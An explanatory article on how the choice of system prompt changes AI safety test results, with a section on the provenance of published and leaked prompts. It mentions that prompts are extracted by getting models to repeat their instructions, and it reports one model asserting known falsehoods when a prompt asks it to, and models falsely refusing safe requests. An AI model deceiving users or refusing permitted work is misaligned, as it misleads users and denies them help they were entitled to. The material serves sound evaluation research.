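# Why the system prompts of well-known AI products are a poor sample for safety testing

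## What system prompts are and who writes them

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, receives before the user's first message. The deployer, meaning the company or person who builds a product on the model, writes it in advance. It applies to every conversation, and users usually can't see it. One model can serve as a coding assistant for one company and a booking clerk for another, and much of the difference comes from the system prompt, which sets the persona, the permitted topics, the tone and the handling of sensitive requests. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the prompts behind commercial AI products, describes the system prompt as the main means by which developers turn a general-purpose model into a particular product.

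Nearly every deployed AI product has a system prompt, so a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves in use has to find or write one to test it with.

### Assembling a request

When a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into a shop's chat window, the model receives much more than that question. The shop's software sends the model a request over an application programming interface (API), the channel through which deployers' programs reach a vendor's models. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, requests to its Claude models have a fixed order: tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages of the conversation.

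A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to look up an order or search the web. The deployer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. When the model calls a tool, the software runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The descriptions are also instructions to the model. *Define tools*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends writing at least three or four sentences for each, covering when the model should and shouldn't use the tool. According to the guide, if a request includes tools, the API writes an opening line about them, then adds formatting rules, the tool definitions and finally the deployer's own system prompt. A tester who copies only the deployer's system prompt therefore misses some of the text that reaches the model.

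OpenAI uses different names for the same arrangement. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, only OpenAI writes "system" messages, and the deployer's instructions go into a "developer" message, which is a system prompt in the ordinary sense. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the deployer's, and the deployer's outrank the user's. Anthropic also treats text in the system position as coming from the application's operator and gives it precedence over what the user types.

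OpenAI may insert its own system messages into API requests, and deployers may not know that these exist, so a test "without a system prompt" is only certain to lack one from the deployer. Anthropic now lets deployers add system messages partway through a conversation, for example to impose a new rule in the middle of a long coding session, so the opening system prompt may not contain all of the deployer's instructions.

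### The vendor's product and the API

People use a vendor's model either through the vendor's own website or app (the product interface) or through something another company has built on the API. In the product interface, the vendor is also the deployer and supplies the system prompt. Anthropic's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and the company publishes a version of it. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt "do not apply to the Claude API". Over the API, the deployer can supply a system prompt or omit it. For example, the instructions field is optional in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers.

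The system prompt in Claude's apps included details about the model for users who ask. In a May 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison described asking Claude Opus 4 over the API what model it was. It answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.

A product also has layers outside its system prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts that surround the model in the system people use. Any of these may affect how ChatGPT handles a harmful request.

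OpenAI defines a developer as a customer of its API, so deployers vary widely. Some build chat interfaces, such as a customer service bot for an online shop. Others feed the model's output into another program that requires an exact format, and no member of the public reads it. Others write instructions inside the vendor's own product, as the makers of "custom GPTs" do in ChatGPT. Deployers include both the vendor's product team and a shop owner who spends an afternoon writing a prompt.

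Deployers keep most of their system prompts private. Lin and colleagues grant that this secrecy is partly legitimate, since it protects design work and makes it harder for attackers to write text that overrides the instructions. Outsiders sometimes learn about a deployer's prompting only when something goes wrong. Lin and colleagues cite, among other cases, a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. They attribute this to missing behavioural constraints, but allow that such failures may have several causes.

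### A short prompt and a long one

Here is an invented system prompt of the kind a small shop might write:

> You are the help assistant for Marlow Street Bikes. Answer customers' questions about orders, repairs and returns, and keep a friendly tone.

That is all of it. A flagship prompt, the system prompt of a widely used and professionally maintained AI product, is too long to reproduce here even as an invention, since real ones commonly run to thousands of words. An outline of an imaginary one might go like this:

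1. Identity: the assistant's name, its maker, the model version, today's date, and what to answer when users ask about subscriptions or about the model itself.
2. Tools: an entry each for web search, file handling, image generation and so on, with the occasions for using each, the syntax of a call, and what to do when a call fails.
3. Formatting: when to use headings, lists and tables, how long an answer should be, how to cite a web page.
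4. Safety policy: how to treat requests that touch on weapons, self-harm, children or medical advice, how to word a refusal, and where to direct a person in distress.
5. Memory: what the assistant may carry over from earlier conversations, and what it must not store or bring up.

These headings follow real prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), a study of leaked and published prompts, sorts their text into much the same categories, and adds legal rules and defences against instructions hidden in outside text. The tools section can cover very different tasks. When Willison asked Claude's chat app in April 2026 to list its tools, the answer included tools for sports data, displaying places on a map and searching past conversations.

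The bike shop's prompt is also realistic. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a one-sentence example of assigning Claude a role, in this case a coding assistant specialising in Python, and comments that "Even a single sentence makes a difference". The same guide has a sample block of well over a hundred words solely about avoiding bullet points and excess formatting. A deployer could reasonably follow either example.

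Suppose a customer, who may have lost the key, asks the bike shop's bot how to cut through a U-lock. The shop's two-sentence prompt doesn't settle whether lock-cutting counts as a question about "repairs", so the model has to decide based on its training. OpenAI trains its models on a few fixed rules that no deployer can lift and a larger number of defaults that apply until somebody overrides them. A two-sentence prompt leaves nearly all of those defaults in place. A flagship prompt may replace, narrow or reinforce many of them, and may well include a paragraph that covers the lock. This difference in defaults is the most obvious way the choice of prompt could change the outcome of a safety test.

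### Scoring a safety test

To test a model's safety, the tester usually chooses a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones, places the same system prompt before each request, and collects the model's responses. A human or automated judge then decides what the model did in each case. To measure the system prompt's effect, the tester repeats the run and changes only the system prompt.

Two public collections of requests recur in this work. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Gupta and Tanwisuth used both to compare system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than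 Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026).

A test made up only of harmful requests cannot distinguish a careful model from a useless one, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, therefore includes safe questions that a sensible model should simply answer, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Its unsafe questions are safe ones changed as little as possible, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. They are needed to identify models that comply with everything, which would score perfectly on the safe questions alone.

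Judging responses is hard, partly because models sometimes refuse and then answer anyway. Röttger and colleagues, who labelled responses by hand, recorded these cases as partial refusal. Mazeika and colleagues use an automated classifier, which receives the response and the behaviour in question and returns a yes or a no. They test candidate classifiers on difficult cases: responses that open with a refusal and then do the harmful thing, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text about some other subject. Gupta and Tanwisuth show their judge, a small language model, only the response, so that the wording of the system prompt cannot influence it. The judge gives a verdict under each of three differently worded rubrics, and a panel of judges settles disagreements.

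Testers calculate two error rates from these verdicts. The unsafe-response rate is the share of test requests to which the model gives a response judged harmful. The false-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the model refuses. Many responses fit neither description, such as a clarifying question or an offer of safer help. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that testers often score a clarifying question as a refusal. When they calculate their own error rates, they count everything other than a refusal as a non-refusal, so a clarifying question in reply to a harmful request counts as a failure to refuse. Two studies can report different rates for identical behaviour because they score such responses differently.

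The two rates tend to move in opposite directions, since a model that refuses more readily gives fewer harmful responses but also turns away more safe requests, and that makes either rate misleading alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the underlying quantities with signal detection theory, a method for describing how an observer tells signals from noise. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA (for "false alarms") the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Then

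d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first number, discriminability, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, the refusal criterion, measures how readily the model refuses overall, and a lower value means it refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

Suppose a tester sends 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests to a model under the bike shop's prompt, and it refuses 180 of the unsafe requests and 25 of the safe ones. H is 0.90 and FA is 0.10, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. The owner then adds a line telling the bot to refuse whenever it is in doubt, and the model now refuses 192 of the unsafe requests and 55 of the safe ones. Failures to refuse unsafe requests have dropped from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so a tester who looked only at those requests would report a safer bot. But d′ is almost unchanged at 2.52, so the model is no better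 at telling the two kinds of request apart. It refuses more of both, which lowers c to −0.49, and more than a fifth of customers with harmless requests now get no answer.

When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite and the formulas fail, so testers apply a small correction to the counts. The formulas also give every harmful request the same weight, so a bot that reveals a song lyric and one that reveals a recipe for a nerve agent can have the same d′.

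### Where the test prompts come from

The requests are public and the arithmetic is standard, but the tester still has to choose a system prompt. Anyone can download the prompts of famous chat assistants and coding tools, from the vendor or from collections of leaked copies. The bike shop's two-sentence prompt sits in the shop's own software, and nobody has a reason to post it. The prompts that are easiest to obtain therefore come from the deployers with the most resources to write them. If that difference affects safety, a score obtained with flagship prompts applies to flagship products and may be too high or too low for the many smaller deployers who use the same models. This claim needs testing, and it could be wrong for either of two reasons. Smaller deployers' prompts might resemble flagship prompts in everything relevant to safety, if the extra length of flagship prompts is mostly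 tool syntax and formatting rules. Or the prompts might differ a great deal while the model's training determines nearly every refusal, so that almost any prompt would do for the test.

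## Deciding which deployments the test result should describe

For at least one family of models, the choice of system prompt greatly changes the result of a safety test. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. This one gives most results on harmful requests twice, once for requests sent over the API with no system prompt and once for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, with a nearly final version of that product's own prompt.

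The basic test consists of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm requested. These are the shares of harmless responses for the four models that Anthropic lists in both conditions:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, product's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
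| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate is 5.33 per cent without a system prompt and 0.47 per cent with the claude.ai system prompt, a factor of eleven. Without a system prompt it does worst of the four models, but on claude.ai it beats Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and nearly ties with Fable 5. A buyer choosing the safer of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would therefore pick a different model depending on which set of results they used, and in both sets the gap between the two models exceeds Anthropic's margins of error.

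The factor of eleven may overstate the difference in real harm, because Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. The graders flagged many responses like this, even when the model was discouraging drug use.

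The system prompt matters more in long conversations than in single messages. To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 passed in 60 per cent of conversations without a system prompt and 94 per cent on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the ranges don't overlap. When tested with single messages on the same subject, its responses were harmless 99.30 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 100 per cent on claude.ai, so a tester who sent only single messages would have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

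Researchers outside the vendors have also found that test results depend on the system prompt. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots accessed through APIs. They ran clinician-written scenarios both with and without a system prompt that stated the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the safety criteria without that prompt and 24.9 per cent with it. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent.

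The question "How safe is this model?" has no single answer until somebody names a target population, the set of deployments or conversations that the result should describe. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use the term context validity for whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another. They raise the question because a model's API and the matching chat product often get different scores, but it also arises between two deployers who use the same API. A test can describe one target population well, such as adults who use Claude's chat app, and be useless for another, such as small shops that answer customers through the API.

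### Weighting the prompts

Once the tester has named a population, the overall unsafe-response rate is a weighted average:

R = Σ w(p) × r(p)

Here r(p) is the unsafe-response rate under prompt p, and w(p) is the weight the tester gives that prompt. The sum runs over all prompts in the target population, and the weights add to 1. A safety test measures r(p), but the tester chooses the weights by deciding what the result is for, often without noticing.

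Take an invented model with 1,001 deployments. One is a flagship product that has 90 per cent of all conversations and an unsafe-response rate of 1 per cent. The other 1,000 are small deployments that share the remaining 10 per cent of conversations, with a rate of 6 per cent. If each prompt counts in proportion to its conversations,

R = 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 6% = 1.5%

and if each deployment counts equally,

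R = (1 × 1% + 1,000 × 6%) / 1,001 ≈ 6%

The model is the same in both lines, and so is every measurement. One tester could honestly publish 1.5 per cent and another 6.

Weighting by conversation suits anyone who cares about the total amount of harm, such as a regulator or the vendor itself. But the rate r(p) comes from a fixed list of harmful requests, and real users don't spread such requests evenly over products. They are more likely to tell a companion app than a bike shop's bot that they want to hurt themselves. It is therefore better to weight each prompt by its share of the harmful requests of the kind being tested. If the small deployments in the example received 20 per cent of those requests instead of 10, R would rise from 1.5 to 2 per cent. An outside tester usually has to guess this share, since only vendors and deployers can see the traffic.

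The owner of the bike shop, by contrast, is about to build one more small deployment, and the model's behaviour in somebody else's flagship product tells her little about her own. The relevant number for her is close to 6 per cent, so she should want each deployment to count equally. The same goes for anyone who advises deployers or writes guidance for them. The drawback is that an abandoned demo then counts as much as a bank's help desk. The tester also has to decide what counts as a single deployment, for example when an agency sells the same bot to forty dentists.

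For the gravest harms, any average can be the wrong summary. Suppose that 6 per cent is only the mean of the small deployments, and that one careless deployer's bot has a rate of 40 per cent. If it handles 0.01 per cent of all conversations, it adds 0.004 percentage points to the conversation-weighted rate, too little to show after rounding. That's acceptable if the harm is a reproduced song lyric, but a person who wants a recipe for a nerve agent can try one deployment after another and needs only one that provides it. A tester concerned about this threat puts all the weight on the worst prompt, which makes R equal to the largest r(p), here 40 per cent.

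A tester can at best put a bound on the worst case, because no sample is certain to include the worst prompt, and the measured worst case can only rise as the tester adds prompts. A deployer can also write a prompt that asks for harmful output outright. The tester therefore has to say which prompts count, for instance only those that a deployer might write in good faith.

### The case for testing with flagship prompts

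The best argument for testing flagship prompts is that they govern so much use. Wang and colleagues cite figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and billions of prompts a day. A tester who cares about total harm and can test only one prompt should choose the one used in the most conversations. Such a prompt is a much better choice than one the tester makes up.

Flagship prompts are the right material for testing claims about the product itself. Someone who asks whether Claude's chat app handles conversations about suicide well needs the 94 per cent figure, and the 60 per cent figure would mislead them. A carefully drawn sample of bike shops' prompts wouldn't answer their question either.

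The weighting formula gives this defence a precise form. Let w be the flagship product's weight, r_f its unsafe-response rate and r_s the average rate of all the other deployments. A tester who uses only the flagship prompt reports r_f, and the error is

R − r_f = (1 − w) × (r_s − r_f)

The error is small if either the flagship prompt covers nearly all of the target population or the other deployments have nearly the same rate as the flagship. In the invented example, the error is only half a percentage point (0.10 × 5), but that is a third of the true rate of 1.5 per cent. If harmful requests are spread across deployments in the same proportions as conversations, the small deployments produce 40 per cent of the unsafe responses from a tenth of the traffic, and the flagship test covers none of those responses.

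Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 allow a rougher calculation with real rates. Suppose that all use outside claude.ai had the unsafe-response rate of the API without a system prompt and received a tenth of the harmful requests. The overall rate would be 0.90 × 0.47 + 0.10 × 5.33, or about 0.96 per cent, twice the rate on claude.ai. Even with a share of only 8 per cent, the use outside claude.ai would produce about half of all the unsafe responses. Real deployers do write prompts, so their rate may be quite different. Still, the calculation shows that when the flagship product's own rate is very low, the overall rate can be much higher even if that product receives 90 per cent of the harmful requests.

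### Where the share of use stops helping

The ChatGPT figure is a count of users with no total to compare it against, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT receives 95 per cent or 50 per cent of the harmful requests that reach OpenAI's models. Some of those requests arrive through shops, schools and apps whose users may not know which model they are talking to.

A prompt's share of conversations also depends on the model it runs with. ChatGPT's prompt is used in a vast number of conversations, but with the models that run in ChatGPT. If a researcher tests that prompt with another company's model, the result describes a combination that almost nobody uses, and ChatGPT's 900 million users are no reason to give it more weight.

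A flagship product can have almost no weight in a target population because its rules exclude those users. Claude.ai, for example, is open only to people aged 18 or over, and Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to adopt additional safeguards. Some teenagers will use claude.ai anyway, but the deployments meant for them, such as a school's homework helper, run on prompts written by other deployers. A result obtained with claude.ai's prompt is therefore weak evidence about those deployments, even if most conversations overall use that prompt. Mock and colleagues' figures are more relevant here, though these researchers also wrote their prompt, which includes the user's age, rather than finding it in use.

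A flagship prompt may also contain fixes for weaknesses that testers have just found in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in conversations about self-harm, the model sometimes suggested substitute methods that clinicians dispute, speculated about diagnoses and wrote at a length that might overwhelm a person in distress. Before the release, Anthropic changed claude.ai's system prompt to tell the model not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, not to suggest techniques that rely on physical discomfort, and to keep its answers short where appropriate. The new prompt also stressed that Claude can't diagnose mental health conditions. The model then behaved appropriately in 90 per cent of the long test conversations about self-harm on claude.ai, compared with 69 per cent on the API without a system prompt.

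Those lines of text protect only the users of claude.ai. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress, and it gives similar advice about child safety in the system card for Fable 5.1. But a small deployer may not read a system card of nearly two hundred pages or act on it. Anthropic also updated the claude.ai prompt for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which "largely dealt with" their weaknesses on self-harm and child safety. When a vendor repairs a model through its own product's prompt, a test with that prompt measures the repair along with the model, and the result will look best on the harms that the vendor had most recently found to be a problem.

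### What developers disclose about prompts

Readers can tell which deployments a published result describes only if the developer says which system prompt it used. Anthropic's recent practice is fairly good. Its card for Fable 5.1 states the two conditions at the start of the chapter on harmful requests and repeats them in the column headings. The condition can also change between tests in the same card, as it does in the one for Opus 5. Anthropic ran its test of political even-handedness (1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides) both with and without the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic notes that this prompt tells the model to be even-handed, so the comparison separates the model's baseline from what consumers will encounter. It ran the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of social bias, only without a system prompt.

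At the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described running self-harm evaluations without Claude's system prompt to get "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies". That is a sensible aim for people who train models, since a long prompt can hide a change in the underlying model. But a request with no system prompt is also a particular setting, and it should not be treated as neutral, because whichever of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 did worse in that setting was the safer of the two in the product.

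Summaries are more likely to mislead than the full tables. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that the model's harmless rate on single requests was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, but the sentence doesn't specify a prompt condition. Anyone who repeats it as a general fact about the two models assumes that they rank the same way under every prompt condition, which was false for Fable 5.1.

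The word "safeguards" can also mislead, because a test run without them may still have used a system prompt. Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 tests of coding and computer use without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. In the Fable 5.1 card, the additional safeguards include real-time probes and offline monitoring. Anthropic left them out of both conditions of its harmful-request tests, including the one that used claude.ai's full system prompt.

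A test depends on users' requests as well as the system prompt, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes where its requests came from. OpenAI compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, some from real use and some from people trying to make the model misbehave. It found that Astra responded more safely and refused fewer harmless requests. Real requests make a test more realistic, but a shop owner who wants to apply the comparison to her own bot also needs to know what instructions preceded them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment results that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, the absence of failures under one set of system prompts does not establish reliability under others.

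The law may not be the reason for Anthropic's two columns. In the card for Fable 5.1, the company lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework covers, but that passage is about assessing systemic risks, and Anthropic doesn't connect the two prompt conditions to it.

Even a card that labels every result leaves out most deployers. Anthropic reports results for two conditions, no system prompt and a long prompt written by a specialist team, and the bike shop has neither. The shop's rate may fall outside the range between the two published figures, because a short prompt can make a model behave worse than it would with none. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to assert things it knows to be false, provided it judges the harm to be low. A shop owner who tells her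 bot to always assure customers that a repair will be ready on time has written such a prompt, probably without thinking of it as a safety matter.

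## Checking where a published or leaked prompt comes from

Some of the texts available online as the system prompt of the Claude or ChatGPT app are published prompts, which the vendor released. Most are leaked prompts, which outsiders extracted from the product or pieced together. Either kind can differ from the prompt that users get, so it's worth finding out where a text came from before building a test on it.

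### What vendors publish

Vendors long treated their system prompts as trade secrets. In March 2024, Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted an early Claude 3 prompt on X, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* (2024). On 26 August 2024, the company began publishing prompts routinely, adding those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its documentation. All three were dated 12 July 2024, as Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*. Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised on X to log later changes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reproduces his post.

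The archive now has a page for each model, with further dated entries where Anthropic revised a prompt after release. Claude Haiku 4.5 has one entry from October 2025 and another from January 2026. The archive is the best source a tester has for any chat product, but it leaves a lot out. It covers Anthropic's consumer apps but not Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of its agents, an omission Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. For current models, Anthropic publishes a single version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when web search is on.

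The published prompts also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools and some rules of conduct. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 included rules for when the model could end a conversation with an abusive user, but the one for Fable 5.1 doesn't. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, the model described a detailed procedure, with several attempts at redirection and then a warning. It said the procedure came from a separate block of text after the core prompt, and it listed other blocks for memory, web search, citations and file creation, which depend on the features enabled in the session. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the procedure must have come from somewhere other than the published prompt.

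xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, began publishing its prompts in May 2025, after somebody made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok's reply bot on X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) calls this a first for a frontier AI company, which is wrong, since Anthropic had been doing it for almost nine months. The Grok collection did include something that Anthropic's doesn't, namely text that xAI places in front of requests sent over its API. This detail comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's grading of AI companies on safety. In November 2025 the institute found published prompts only at Anthropic and xAI, and none for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

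xAI has since let its collection go stale. In September 2026 the list of repositories kept by xAI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts. The company announced Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to the list of news items on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page, so the newest published prompt is almost nine months older than that model. By April 2026 Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, was already describing Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise credits Anthropic with "continuous industry-leading transparency" in this area.

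Some coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok Build, are better documented than any chat product because their makers release the source code. A tester can read the code that assembles the request and see which text it adds and when, although the vendor's servers may add more. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons unless the user's query calls for it. He also found prompt files that Codex injects automatically at the end of a turn.

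The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to provide the system prompt in a document called the Model Report. That report is for the regulator, so outside testers may never see it.

### How leaked prompts reach the collections

Volunteers maintain several large collections of leaked prompts on GitHub. The largest that researchers have studied is system_prompts_leaks, run by Ásgeir Thor Johnson. Beam's directory entry, *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, lists 68,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), 25 contributors, and files for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Cursor and Kimi, among others. CL4R1T4S is also well known, and system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools has more than a hundred files.

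Contributors obtain prompts by getting the product's model to repeat its instructions, searching software that the vendor has shipped to users' computers, or rebuilding a prompt from fragments.

When a model repeats its instructions, it generates the text as it generates any other answer, and it may summarise, skip or invent parts. A website that collects such files has two different copies of the prompt for Grok 3. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated 23 April, reads like a report about a prompt. It opens with "the system prompts and guidelines for Grok 3" as of that day, followed by headings and labelled bullet points such as "Identity" and "Tools". The copy that Leaked System Prompts dates 4 May addresses the model directly ("You are Grok 3 built by xAI") and describes its abilities in full sentences. A third capture, phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*,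 has nearly the same sentences as the May copy. Two separate captures a week apart would hardly agree so closely if the model had invented the text, so the April copy is less trustworthy.

When asked for its prompt, a model with web search can also return a copy that someone else posted online. In July 2025 a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok. One explanation Willison considered in *14 posts tagged "grok"* was that the model had searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. This kind of error becomes more likely as prompt collections become more popular.

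Repeating the extraction helps to check whether a prompt is real. Willison tried several approaches on ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. Agreement between different models is stronger evidence, because two models working separately are very unlikely to invent the same instructions. Willison's *57 posts tagged "system-prompts"* describes an example from WebDev Arena, a site that gives two models the same programming task and shows the results side by side. When Willison asked for a page displaying the system prompt, both of the resulting apps displayed the same text.

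The people who run the collections may then edit what they receive. In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) relays a message from Johnson, who had cleaned up a leaked Claude prompt to make it more "human-readable" and posted the new version. Such edits help readers but make the file less suitable for testing, because models can respond to formatting and the text no longer quite matches what the product sends. Some circulating files have "raw" in their names, and those are preferable for testing.

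Outside checks are limited. LeakHub, a community site for confirming leaks, marks a prompt as verified once two users vouch for it, and it awards points for contributions. Two users who ask a model the same question in the same way could receive the same summary of the prompt rather than its actual text.

### How many files have a second copy

Patsakis and colleagues merged four of these collections between 17 June and 11 July 2026. They discarded licences, scripts, tool specifications without natural-language instructions and similar material, which left 407 files from 62 vendors. Of these, 231 came from system_prompts_leaks, so more than half of the corpus depends on how one collection gathers its files. Only 31 files are official, and all are copies of Anthropic's published prompts archived in Johnson's collection. A file from a collection with "leaks" in its name may therefore be text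 that the vendor published itself.

To find copies of the same document, the researchers broke each file into overlapping runs of five words. They then compared pairs of files by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct runs found in both files divided by the number found in either. Two files from the same vendor counted as a match if they scored 0.85 or more, unless their filenames named different models. The exception was needed because the prompts Anthropic issues on the same day for an Opus and a Sonnet model can score 0.97, which also means that a file labeled with the wrong model would be very hard to detect from its text.

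This procedure found 29 clusters of near-duplicates, covering 66 files. The other 341 files, or 84 per cent, have no match in another collection. The researchers kept the duplicates in the corpus because they regard agreement between collections as evidence that a capture is faithful. That holds only if the captures were independent, and contributors can copy files from one collection into another. Small differences like those between the two Grok captures suggest independence, because copied files tend to share even their typing errors. A file without a match may still be a faithful capture, since heavy tidying could push a true copy below 0.85.

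### Published and leaked versions of the same Claude prompt

For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues had both the published prompt and a leaked one, and could measure how much of the first reappears in the second. Let P be the set of five-word runs in the published text and L the set in the leaked text. Then

containment = (number of runs in both P and L) / (number of runs in P)

Jaccard similarity would be misleading here. If a 3,000-word published prompt appeared word for word in a 20,000-word leaked file, its containment would be 100 per cent but the Jaccard similarity only about 0.15, because the denominator would include everything else in the leaked file.

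The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the share of the leaked file that the vendor's own text confirms. It is calculated from the other three columns as containment times the length of the published text, divided by the length of the leaked text.

| Model | Published, words | Leaked, words | Containment | Leaked text confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% | 13% |
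| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% | 5% |

Four of the five leaked files contain most of the published prompt, which is good evidence that they come from the real product. But most of each leaked file has no official text to compare it with. Somebody could paste Anthropic's published prompt into a file and add 15,000 words of invented tool instructions, and the file would still contain 100 per cent of the published prompt. Nobody has any obvious reason to do this, but a contributor could plausibly fill gaps in one capture with pieces of another without meaning to mislead anyone.

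Mean containment is 76 per cent, or 86 per cent without Sonnet 4.6. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't prove that the leaked file is bad. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt and runs others, so the file may be an accurate copy of an unpublished version. It may also come from a different date, or an editor may have reworded it.

Light editing lowers containment quickly. In the Grok 3 captures, one sentence refers to content "uploaded by user" in the May version and "uploaded by users" in the April one. The May sentence has fourteen words, and five of its ten five-word runs include the changed word. That one-letter difference cuts the sentence's containment to 50 per cent, even if the comparison ignores capitals and punctuation. A containment of 80 per cent can therefore mean that a fifth of the instructions are missing, or that all of them are present with a few small changes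 scattered through the text.

The published and leaked texts also differ in what they are mostly about. On average, the published prompts have 3,080 words, of which 34.5 per cent are safety policy and 17.1 per cent concern tools. The leaked ones average 20,215 words, with 8.9 per cent on safety and 57.2 per cent on tools. Multiplying lengths by shares gives:

- safety policy: about 1,060 words in the published text and 1,800 in the leaked text
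- tools: about 530 words in the published text and 11,560 in the leaked text

The share of safety text falls by three-quarters, but the amount grows by about 740 words. A tester who saw only the percentages might conclude that the real product has a weaker safety policy than the one in the published prompt, when it appears to have more safety text, spread through a much longer document. Patsakis and colleagues describe the additional 17,000 or so words as tool and protocol material, but by their own percentages, only about 11,000 of those words concern tools, and over 5,000 concern neither tools nor safety.

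These amounts are approximate because a simple program sorted the text by keywords and assigned each whole paragraph to one category. In a small check of 48 paragraphs, it classified 35 correctly, including four of the six it had labelled as safety policy. Errors at that rate could account for some or all of the 740 extra words of safety text, but not for the twentyfold growth in tool text. All five pairs also come from one vendor. xAI's repository might allow a similar comparison for older Grok models, but it wasn't part of this corpus.

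### Why leaked histories exaggerate change

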